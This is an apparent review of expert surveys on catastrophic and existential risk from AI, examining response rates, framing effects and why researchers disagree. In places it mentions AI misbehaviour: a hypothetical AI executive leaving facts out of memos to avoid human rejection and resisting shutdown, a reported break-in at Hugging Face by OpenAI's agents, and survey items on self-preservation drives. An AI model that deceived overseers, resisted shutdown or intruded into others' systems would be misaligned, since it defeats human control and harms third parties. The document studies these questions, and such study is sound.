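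### Forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has more recent figures. The institute, which ran the 2022 forecasting tournament, also surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of AI experts who answer new questions every few months. Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and also included superforecasters and members of the public.

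The institute defined a global catastrophe as one that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. With eight billion people alive, that means more than 800 million deaths. Respondents estimated the probability of such a catastrophe under two assumptions about AI. In the slow scenario, AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at both intellectual and physical tasks by then. These were the median experts' estimates for an AI-related catastrophe:

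| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the estimated risk by five for 2050 and 2100, and by more than twelve for 2030, though from a very small base. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society and governments less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would become that large. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and frighten governments into imposing protections.

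The 10% figure assumes rapid progress, so it is not the panel's overall estimate of the risk. An expert who accepted both median estimates for 2100, and gave the rapid scenario a 30% chance and the slow one 70%, would put the overall risk at 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%. Someone who has become more confident of rapid progress since June should move closer to 10%. AI's results in mathematics are a reason for more confidence, but the rapid scenario also requires AI to equal the best humans at physical work.

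The experts also estimated the risk of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause, including war and disease. If AI progress is rapid, the median estimate for 2100 is 15%. The institute calculated the share of this total risk that each expert attributed to AI. The median share was 67% in the rapid scenario and roughly 30% in the slow one. Experts who gave a high share argued that AI is becoming so involved in every kind of disaster that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Part of the 67% may therefore be risk from wars or pandemics that AI makes worse, rather than from AI escaping control.

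The institute's definition includes disasters from which humanity recovers and excludes a permanent loss of control that kills nobody, so none of these figures is an estimate of existential risk. The panel's figures and ESPAI's therefore cannot confirm or refute each other, even where they are similar.

Experts considered smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters were far less worried than AI experts about extinction, so the gap between the two groups may depend on how extreme the outcome is. Respondents most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

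Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. This did not count as restricting an initial release because the models had already been released.

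The panel is also a different kind of sample from ESPAI's. AI Impacts contacted people because they had published at particular conferences in a particular year, so it can report what share of a known population replied. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same panel repeatedly, which makes it easier to track changes of mind and collect detailed reasons. But the panel's median describes only its members' views, and there is no list of conference authors to check it against.

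*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at Harvard University that asked the audience of an event on the subject a version of ESPAI's extinction question. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. People who attend such an event are likely to be worried already, which may explain some of the gap, but the wording and answer format also differed, and AI had advanced in the two years between the surveys.

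In another study, described by MIT Sloan, 272 international experts assessed AI's risks under two scenarios. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts typically answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's views between rounds. The experts put catastrophic risks from AI far above the level that people normally consider tolerable. The LEAP results agree in one respect, since even LEAP's slow scenario implies a 2% chance of more than 800 million deaths.

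### Results still to come, and the events of 2026

A new ESPAI would be the best way to find out whether machine learning researchers have changed their minds, because it asks similar people the same questions. AI Impacts ran one in 2024 but does not seem to have published the results. In October 2025, its *FAQ* described them as forthcoming. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still compared 241 language models' answers to ESPAI's extinction question with the answers researchers gave in 2023.

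The UCL survey is old by the standards of the field. Tech Brew notes that its respondents answered before reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem at length before they reply. The AAAI, Bao and Pew surveys had all appeared by March 2026, and Field's smaller survey of why experts disagree dates from 2025.

LEAP's Wave 9 is much more recent, but it closed in June. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which led the company to pause part of its work on frontier models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis followed in the autumn. Researchers might have become more worried since then, but we can't assume so, because their estimates of extinction risk hardly changed after ChatGPT's release.

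Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This is one sign of a change, since only 35% preferred slower progress in the 2023 ESPAI. But the ESPAI question was about the worldwide rate of progress in AI as a whole, and a researcher could want to restrain a few frontier companies while hoping that the rest of the field speeds up. A news report of one survey does not establish that researchers have turned against rapid development, because differences in the questions or respondents could also explain the gap.

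## Can the surveys' extinction estimates be trusted?

In the 2023 ESPAI, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. A few months later, news outlets ran headlines saying that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Critics have objected to almost every part of the survey, including who answered it, how AI Impacts worded the questions and who paid for it. In October 2025, AI Impacts replied to the main objections in an FAQ by Katja Grace, who has led every ESPAI.

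### How much depends on the people who did not reply

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part in its survey. If worried researchers were more likely to answer than unworried ones, the published figures are too high. This would be non-response bias, an error that arises when people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who do not.

A short formula shows how much the result depends on the missing 85%. Let *r* be the share of invited researchers who replied, *a* the share of those respondents who gave 5% or more, and *b* the share of the non-respondents who would have done so. The share of all invited researchers who hold this view is then:

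*ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*

Of the invited researchers, 15% responded, and 58% of those gave extinction or something as bad at least a 5% chance. That group makes up 8.7% of everyone invited (0.15 × 0.58 = 0.087). For most invited researchers to hold this view, about 49% of the non-respondents would also have to hold it ((0.5 − 0.087) ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.49).

The overall share would be 9% if none of the non-respondents held this view and 94% if all of them did. Narrowing that range requires information about the non-respondents that the replies can't provide. The majority would disappear if about 49% of non-respondents held the view, only nine percentage points below the 58% among respondents.

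The same arithmetic shows how strong the self-selection would have to be. In the table, "worried" means giving 5% or more.

| How much likelier worried researchers were to reply | True share who are worried |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 58% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 48% |
| 2 times as likely | 41% |
| 3 times as likely | 32% |

The majority disappears if worried researchers were about 1.4 times as likely to reply as the others, for example if 17.4% of them replied and 12.6% of the others did. In *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter argued that even a ratio of 2 was implausibly large for a survey that was presented as being about progress in AI. The commenter noted that some groups, such as academics and junior authors, had been about 1.5 times as likely to reply as others, and expected any effect of opinion on response rates to be about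 that size. That may be right, but a ratio of 1.5 would be enough to turn the majority into a minority. Even a ratio of 3, though, would leave about a third of researchers worried. A modest difference in response rates could therefore overturn the claim that *most* AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of disaster, but the claim that *many* do would be hard to overturn.

Another commenter in the discussion said a 15% response rate was too low to learn much from and pointed out that the medical journal *JAMA* asks for more than 60%. AI Impacts answers that low rates are normal for surveys of this kind. It cites Hamilton's analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median response rate of 26% and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. This shows that AI Impacts' response rate was about as high as anyone could expect, but a low response rate can bias the results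 even when it is normal.

### Evidence about the non-respondents

AI Impacts tried to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they took the survey. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. It did include some of the organisers' names and affiliations and links to earlier surveys, so a recipient who knew AI Impacts could have guessed that extinction would come up. In 2022 Grace tried different logos on the invitations, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety, and got similar response rates of 8–9% before reminders. She says this was not a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time.

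Payment also helps, because $50 for about 15 minutes' work attracts people with no particular interest in the subject. Before the main 2023 survey, AI Impacts offered the money to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. Doubling the payment may not help further. In the forum discussion, a member of the survey team recalled trying $100 the year before and said that "if anything it lowered the response rate". AI Impacts suggests paying some researchers much more than $50 and measuring the effect. That would be a better test than arguing about the invitation, because it would recruit some of the people who normally don't respond and show whether they answer differently.

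In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. AI Impacts argues that if many unconcerned researchers had disliked questions about extinction enough to avoid the survey, more of them would have quit when they reached those questions. This is reasonable but not conclusive, since people who start a paid survey have a reason to finish it whatever they think of the questions. In 2022 only 73% of respondents finished, according to Grace and colleagues, but the median answer was the same as in 2023.

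Another 492 people opened the 2023 survey and left without answering anything. They could see only the first three pages, and extinction first appears on the third. If all of them would have given less than 5%, including them would lower the worried share from 58% to 49%. This is an extreme case, because many of them probably left before the third page, but it again shows that the majority is slim.

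Grace and colleagues also looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average researcher, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. None of these differences seems able to explain the 5% median. Women, for example, expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. The shortage of replies from Asia probably made the results slightly less alarming, because respondents who had studied there gave higher probabilities of extinction. But critics mainly suspect that respondents differ in opinion from non-respondents who are otherwise like them, and a comparison of sex, region and citations cannot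 detect that.

The best evidence that committed campaigners are not responsible for the 5% median comes from respondents who had hardly considered the subject. AI Impacts asked all respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The lowest two of the five answers were "very little" (for example, "I can't remember thinking about this") and "a little" (it had come up in conversation a few times). Among respondents who chose either, the median probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. Only 10.3% of respondents had given the subject "a great deal" of thought. People who have barely thought about a danger are unlikely to have joined a survey because they feared it.

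This result does not rule out every kind of non-response bias. A researcher who has given the subject little thought may still have deleted the invitation because the subject seemed silly. The result also raises another problem, because it means that for many respondents 5% was a first reaction rather than a considered judgment. One commenter in the forum discussion considered this a much larger complication than non-response.

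Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment. Thinking about the subject may have raised their estimates, or people who were already worried may have thought about it more. Grace and colleagues also report that 71% of such respondents gave more than a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome. That figure is probably a mistake, because the median answer to the same question in another of the paper's tables is 5% for people who had thought more, so at least half of them gave 5% or less.

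### Response rates in ESPAI and the UCL survey

O'Donovan and colleagues, who ran the UCL survey, criticise how ESPAI frames its questions, but their own survey is more exposed to non-response bias. They report a response rate of 7.6% and AI Impacts reports 4% for the same survey; both figures are correct because they count different things. The percentages below are shares of the people invited, excluding ESPAI invitations that bounced.

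| Stage | ESPAI 2023 | UCL survey |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 18,459 | 99,516 |
| Opened or started the survey | 3,270 (17.7%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 (15.0%) | Not reported |
| Finished | 2,650 (14.4%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Included in the main analysis | 2,778 (15.0%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

The UCL team reports a 7.6% response rate for its survey, which includes everyone who started it, while AI Impacts puts the rate at 4% by counting only the people whose answers the UCL team analysed. For its own survey, ESPAI, AI Impacts counts anyone who answered at least one question. The fairest comparison uses only people who finished, which gives 14% for ESPAI and 5% for the UCL survey. The UCL figure may still be slightly too low, because the team does not report how many invitations bounced.

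AI Impacts also complains that the UCL survey's organisers chose the population themselves in a way that was not transparent, apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys, and reported no attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias. O'Donovan and colleagues partly answer the first two complaints in a paper published in March 2026, after the FAQ. They describe how they chose which authors to survey, and explain that they kept only completed surveys whose respondents had ticked "yes" on the consent form. The third complaint still stands, because the team offered no payment and did not compare respondents with non-respondents, though they assume that some self-selection took place.

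Nobody knows which way this self-selection skewed the sample. An unpaid survey about AI and society could attract researchers who care about bias and misinformation, or researchers tired of hearing about any of AI's dangers. With *r* at 0.04 in the formula, the result would depend almost entirely on the 96% who are missing from the analysis. Anyone who dismisses ESPAI's 5% because of its response rate therefore has even more reason to dismiss the UCL survey's finding that 3% of researchers worry most about existential risk.

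### Dietterich's refusal and van Erven's regret

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the 2023 ESPAI questions and declined to answer them. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to questions that told respondents to assume someone would eventually build high-level machine intelligence, an assumption not every researcher shares. He thought people could use almost any answer to such a question to support an alarming conclusion.

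The question with five possible outcomes asks respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which can raise their answers. A researcher might think there is a 50% chance that it will ever exist, and a 10% chance that it would lead to extinction if it did. She sees a 5% chance of extinction by this route, but she would answer 10%. However, the three other questions about extinction or disempowerment did not include this assumption, and their medians were no lower, so the assumption can't explain the headline figure.

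Dietterich also argued that merely asking about extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. AI Impacts points out that half of the respondents considered everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before seeing any mention of extinction. That makes the survey more balanced than some critics suggest, but the mention of extinction may still have had an effect. AI Impacts could check by comparing that half's extinction estimates with the other half's.

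His refusal is an example of opinion-driven non-response. Grace knows of a few such cases. In 2024 she gave people who declined the survey a link to explain why, but only twelve of the tens of thousands invited to the survey used it. Two of the twelve cited, among their reasons, the consequences they expected such research to have. Twelve people are far too few to establish how common this motive is.

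Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that the survey encouraged "baseless speculation about human extinction", because it did not specify how extinction would come about, what the AI would be able to do or when. His criticism is reasonable, because one respondent may have been thinking of terrorists with an engineered virus and another of machines that nobody can switch off, and the data would not show the difference. But a question about one detailed scenario would cover only that scenario, and nobody could list all the others. Respondents also gave higher answers to ESPAI's more specific question about a failure to control AI than to its general question, so more detail would make the answers easier to interpret but not necessarily more accurate.

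Grace replied to such criticism that it is worth finding out whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. Dietterich would prefer funding for careful studies of each risk and benefit. The two proposals are compatible, because a survey measures only what researchers think of the danger, which the studies would investigate directly.

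Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face criticised AI Impacts for leaving out the main AI ethics conferences even after expanding its survey from two venues to six. Authors from the four new venues gave much the same answers as authors from NeurIPS and ICML, which suggests that the choice among general AI venues matters little, but does not show how people at the ethics conferences would have answered. Mitchell ignored her own invitation, as she usually does when strangers ask her for more work, and suspected that such surveys overrepresent junior people. The citation figures support that suspicion, but senior and junior respondents gave similar answers.

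### The gap between 2047 and 2116

ESPAI's forecasts about dates show how strongly an apparently minor change of wording can affect researchers' answers, which is known as a framing effect. AI Impacts asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation*, a milestone it calls full automation of labour. It told both groups to consider what would be feasible, not when companies would adopt it.

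| Probability | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% | 2047 | 2116 |

A surgeon's job consists of tasks, such as examining patients, operating and writing notes. Machines that can do every task can therefore do every job, so the two dates should be almost the same. But they are 69 years apart at the 50% level, and the gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap can't be due to more cautious people having received the question about jobs.

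Grace and colleagues do not know why the questions about tasks and occupations produced different answers. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about occupations, respondents had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the jobs that are hardest to automate may have made full automation seem further away.

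The form of the question also affected the answers. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents how many years it would take until there was a 10%, 50% or 90% chance that machines had reached a milestone. It gave the other half fixed years and asked for the probability. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years and the second group's within 34.

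*High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes from such differences that AI researchers do not seem to base their answers on a consistent model of the future. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, which reanalyses the 2023 data, Tom Adamczewski found evidence that news coverage had reported the dates for tasks far more widely than the dates for occupations. Readers who see only the date for tasks, 2047, get a much firmer impression of expert opinion than those who see both.

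Researchers whose predicted dates shift by decades when a question is reworded may not have stable estimates of extinction risk either. AI Impacts varied the wording of its extinction questions, and the medians stayed between 5% and 10%, which is reassuring. But all of these questions asked for a percentage and described a similar outcome, so comparing them cannot show whether the answer format affects the estimates.

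### How many people answered about extinction

Each of ESPAI's 2,778 respondents saw only one of three versions of the question about extinction, chosen at random, and 2,637 of them (95%) answered the version they saw. Only 655 people answered the version about extinction within the next hundred years, which some readers have wrongly taken to mean that most respondents skipped it. The question with five outcomes went to everybody, and 97% answered it.

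AI Impacts uses this method throughout the survey to ask more questions without making the survey longer for each respondent. Most questions go to between 5% and 50% of respondents. Because a computer selects them at random, the smaller group is a fair sample of all respondents, though the results are less precise. Of the 655 people who received the hundred-year question, 41% gave a probability of 10% or more. As an estimate of how all respondents would have answered, that figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The objection was stronger in 2022, when only 149 people answered the general extinction question and the margin was up to eight points.

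People who skipped individual questions can't have changed the results much. AI Impacts considers the worst case, in which the least worried 5% of respondents left before the end and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the extinction question. The median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is still 5%. This calculation covers only people who started the survey, so it does not account for the much larger number who never replied.

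### Does an answer of 5% mean one in twenty?

A respondent who considers extinction possible but extremely unlikely still has to give a number. A commenter in the forum discussion suspected that many respondents chose 5% to mean "small chance, don't know", and therefore treated 5% as an upper limit on what the typical researcher believes.

One experiment gives this suspicion some support. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 tournament that brought AI experts and superforecasters together. The same project surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, the researchers showed people from this sample examples of probabilities, such as that of death by lightning (1 in 300,000), and had them answer in the form "1-in-X". The median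 fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that ESPAI has this problem. A respondent who believed the chance was 0.0001% and wanted a whole number would naturally enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also answered 10% or 50%, and they can hardly all have meant a tiny chance. People who had thought a lot about the subject, and so had more practice with remote risks, gave similar or higher estimates. Grace also knows of only one experiment that has found such a large effect.

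The first of these arguments is the weakest, because the college graduates did what is supposed to be implausible. Their median was 2% in one format and practically zero in the other. The argument about higher answers is stronger, because nearly half of ESPAI respondents gave 10% or more, and it is hard to believe that so many people who use probabilities in their work meant less than one in a million.

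The lower figure is not necessarily more accurate either. The follow-up changed both the answer format and the examples, and a list that includes lightning deaths may itself push people towards tiny numbers. An estimate of 1 in 30 million also implies extraordinary confidence about a technology that does not yet exist. Most likely, the graduates had no settled estimate and let the question's format and examples guide their answers.

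It is unknown whether machine learning researchers would behave the same way. An experiment could randomly assign them to four groups, which would answer in either percentages or odds, with or without the examples. This would separate the effect of the format from that of the examples and show whether ESPAI's median would stay about the same. Without such a test, the survey is much better evidence that many researchers do not rule out a disaster than that they give it a one-in-twenty chance.

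### Are AI researchers good at forecasting AI?

Respondents know how AI systems work and have watched them improve. But extinction would also depend on how companies, armies and governments behave, which a professor of machine learning may understand no better than other educated people. Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting" and cite research in which subject experts forecast poorly.

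The respondents' record of forecasting AI is mixed at best. In 2023 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics. They put the mathematical milestone after 2040, but AI had settled several such problems by the end of 2026. Mathematics is close to many of the respondents' own work, so this mistake gives little reason to trust their forecasts about politics and war. But it doesn't show that their extinction estimates are too low, because people can be wrong about when a capability will arrive and right about what happens afterwards, or the reverse.

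Individual estimates also vary so widely that most of them must be far from the truth. The average of many poor guesses can still be good if the errors are independent, because guesses that are too high cancel out those that are too low. But researchers probably do not make independent errors, since they read the same papers, follow the same news and know the same famous colleagues. Averaging does not remove an error they all share, however many of them answer.

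AI Impacts defends collecting such guesses on two grounds. First, people have often claimed or assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, which would be a good reason for the public to relax if it were true. A survey can show that it is false even if the respondents are poor forecasters. Second, policy depends on guesses, because a government has to guess how large the danger is whether it restricts AI or leaves it alone. The need to guess is a good reason to ask researchers what they think, but not to prefer their answers to those of superforecasters, whose median estimate of extinction from AI in the 2022 tournament was about an eighth of the AI experts'.

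### The sponsors' interest

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Scientific American reports that AI Impacts has also received money from Effective Altruism Funds, and that supporters of effective altruism previously funded campaigns about existential risk from AI. Some researchers therefore suspect that the movement's views influenced the questions.

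Grace replies that money for this kind of research has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any particular funder. She adds that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on payments to reduce non-response bias and then introduce a bias on purpose. She has also written an essay setting out counterarguments to the view that AI will drive humanity extinct.

These are good answers to a charge of manipulation, but a sponsor's interests can affect what a survey measures without anyone being dishonest. An organisation concerned about extinction will tend to ask about extinction, and newspapers will then report the answers. O'Donovan and colleagues' interests may also have shaped their survey. They began their project with an interest in making AI research more democratic, asked researchers about their worries in general, and concluded that policymakers should attend to harms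 the public already cares about instead of speculating about future ones.

Outsiders can at least check the ESPAI analysis. Grace and colleagues registered the 2023 survey and their analysis in advance, published the questions and anonymised answers, and put the results through peer review. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* also announced open-source code that anyone can use to repeat the calculations or try different methods. Outsiders could therefore find errors or selective arithmetic, but they couldn't learn how people would have answered questions that AI Impacts did not ask.

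### What people can cite the figures for

ESPAI is conclusive evidence against the claim that hardly any AI researchers take existential risk seriously. In 2023, more than 1,500 published researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Even if none of the non-respondents agreed with them, they would be about 9% of everyone AI Impacts reached.

The surveys are also useful for comparisons, such as between years or between worries. A bias that stays about the same from one survey to the next distorts each figure but has much less effect on the difference between them. The finding that estimates of extinction hardly moved between 2022 and 2023 is therefore more trustworthy than the estimates themselves. Some doubt remains because AI Impacts invited authors from more venues in 2023. But 58% of the 2023 participants had published at one of the two original conferences, and their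 opinions were very similar to those of the full sample.

Most of the AI researchers who answered see at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. The same may well be true of the whole field, but a modest non-response bias would make it false, so "most respondents" is safer wording than "most AI researchers". Presenting 5% as the probability that AI will wipe out humanity is a more serious mistake. Grace asks readers to treat the figures as rough estimates, and would often rather see them lead to urgent, more dedicated research than have anyone act on the exact numbers.

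Quotations also need to keep the words "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". AI Impacts included them to cover any outcome that would effectively end humanity, even if some people survived, so nobody can tell how much of the 5% refers to everyone dying. Some respondents mentioned other disasters in their written comments, and AI Impacts suspects that literal extinction accounts for only a small part of the total.

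## Which researchers worry more, and why?

The median ESPAI respondent put the chance of extinction at 5%, but some put it near zero and others at 50% or more. Two smaller projects looked for the reasons. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) draws on interviews with 97 AI researchers about the main arguments for worrying. Severin Field then turned the interviewees' objections into a questionnaire for 111 AI experts, and reports the results in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025).

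### What 97 researchers thought of the arguments

The interviews took place in February and March 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, 92 participants were randomly selected from researchers who had submitted papers to the 2021 NeurIPS or ICML conferences, and the other five came from recommendations. About two thirds of the 97 worked only in universities, and doctoral students were the largest group.

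In conversations of 40 to 60 minutes, Gates put two arguments to the researchers. The first, the alignment problem, was that highly intelligent systems will not optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being switched off or restricted. This is an example of instrumental convergence, which Stuart Russell had illustrated in 2019 with a coffee-fetching robot. Interviewees imagined an AI chief executive that needs human approval for its plans. If people keep rejecting those plans, the system can do its job better by leaving facts that people might object to out of its memos, even though nobody designed it to preserve itself.

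Of the 95 people who responded to the first argument, 55 accepted it at some point in the conversation and 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 did both. Of the 91 who responded to the second argument, 55 accepted it at some point.

Yann LeCun had already raised several of the common objections in 2019. Some interviewees expected developers to solve alignment in the ordinary course of building AI, or to catch problems in testing. Others said that nobody would write such a dangerous objective, that alignment need not be perfect, or that humans are often misaligned with one another too. People mostly answered the second argument by saying that designers would avoid creating the incentive or that humans and other AI systems would supervise the machine. Another 17 were more worried about people misusing AI, and 11 thought humanity faced worse large-scale risks.

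Gates concludes that believing AGI will happen is roughly a precondition for worrying about it. Three quarters of the interviewees said at some point in the conversation that it would, though often not for 50 years or more. However, expecting AGI soon does not seem to be enough to make people worry. In 2023, ESPAI respondents' forecast dates became much earlier, but their estimates of the chance of extinction barely changed.

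### Did the interviews change anyone's mind?

Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of those, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new in their work.

The follow-up included no question about what the effect was. About 60% of those who had not accepted the alignment argument reported a lasting effect, compared with 45% of those who had accepted it. Some of the sceptics may have been persuaded, but others may have found better reasons for their doubts. The researchers were replying to the person who had interviewed them, which may have encouraged polite answers, and there was no comparison group. The interviews clearly interested many researchers, but they are weak evidence that hearing the arguments makes people more worried.

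### Field's survey and its two clusters of opinion

Field emailed 1,090 people, about 10% of whom responded. Most of the people emailed had written NeurIPS papers, and the group also included about 100 doctoral students and 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts. Two thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety. Most of the AI safety researchers in the sample came from ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge that also funded the survey.

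Field used the language model Claude to extract objections from 42 of the interview transcripts, then turned the nine most common into statements for the survey. Respondents rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement (shortened) | Share who agreed | Academics' average | Safety researchers' average |
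|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 3.18 | 1.86 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare that people should care about | 57% | 3.29 | 4.29 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 2.40 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 3.09 | 2.57 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% | 3.27 | 1.57 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 2.93 | 1.29 |
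| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 51% | 3.35 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.29 | 2.14 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.95 | 4.71 |

The 77% in the last row is not the share of experts who are worried. Since 43% also thought that people overstate the risks, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. They may think the danger is exaggerated but still want someone competent to look into it.

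Field found that answers tended to fall into two clusters. In the first, "AI as a controllable tool", respondents think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that the risks are overstated and that an off switch will always work. In the second, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", they expect self-preservation drives to emerge and think technical researchers should be concerned. Opinions about building AGI split the same way. Respondents who thought humanity should never build it rated the off-switch statement 1.8 on average, while those who wanted it soon rated it 3.4.

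These are clusters of statements, and Field did not sort the respondents into two camps. The paper's diagram links two beliefs if their correlation is at least 0.25, on a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect match. At 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other, so many respondents probably held some views from each cluster. The survey is good evidence that disagreement about risk is partly disagreement about what kind of thing AI will be, but not that researchers form two opposing groups.

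### How many experts knew the vocabulary of AI safety?

Field also asked people how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning. The table shows the share who had never heard of an idea or had only heard of it, with one specialised machine learning term for comparison.

| Idea | Meaning | All experts | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 30% |
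| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | Different goals leading to the same intermediate aims | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Having AI pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 80% |
| Markov random fields | A statistical model of how connected variables depend on one another | 41% | 44% |

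Only 21% knew instrumental convergence fairly well or better. The paper's abstract mistakenly says that only 21% had "heard of" it, but people who had only heard of the term are in the 63%. A researcher may also know the idea without knowing its name. Half of the experts expected advanced AI to develop self-preservation drives, more than twice the share who knew the term well. It is also not unusual for academics to be unfamiliar with a specialised term, since 44% had little or no knowledge of Markov random fields, which come from their own field.

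### Does familiarity with AI safety make researchers worry?

Experts who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for about 5% of the variation in opinion, although Field calls the link between unfamiliarity and lower concern strong. Similarly, 29% of those who knew the term well thought future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the others. Only about 23 people knew the term well, so the gap would have disappeared if two or three of them had answered differently.

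The sample may have produced part of this link. Safety researchers know the vocabulary and worry about the risks, and Field recruited most of those in the sample through a single fellowship. There seem to have been only seven or eight of them, but few other respondents knew the terms, so even a group this small could affect the result. About 26 people knew scalable oversight well, and four of them (15%) agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. If all the safety researchers were among the 26 and none of them agreed, the share among the other 18 or 19 would be a little over a fifth. Excluding the safety researchers would then narrow the gap but not close it, and the remaining gap would depend on very few people.

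The interviews make it less likely that recruitment explains the whole link. Only three interviewees already worked on alignment, yet Gates found that people who had heard of AI safety or alignment were slightly more likely to accept the arguments. Nearly two thirds of those who had heard of alignment accepted the first argument, compared with just over half of those who had not.

Field ran a small experiment on whether learning about AI safety makes people more worried. Each respondent read one of four short, randomly assigned passages: Stuart Russell's explanation of the alignment problem, an older warning about several technologies, a dramatic account of AI in the near future, or a magazine article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. They rated the nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Only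 87 people remained at that stage, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. It also tested only five minutes of reading, and someone who spends months on the literature might react differently.

It is equally possible that people who are already worried read about the danger and learn the vocabulary as they do so. Field's survey measured familiarity and concern at the same time, so it cannot show which came first.

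AI Impacts points out that ESPAI respondents who had barely thought about the subject gave a median of 5%, the same as the whole sample. This is compatible with Field's result, because a well-read minority can be more worried than everyone else without moving the median.

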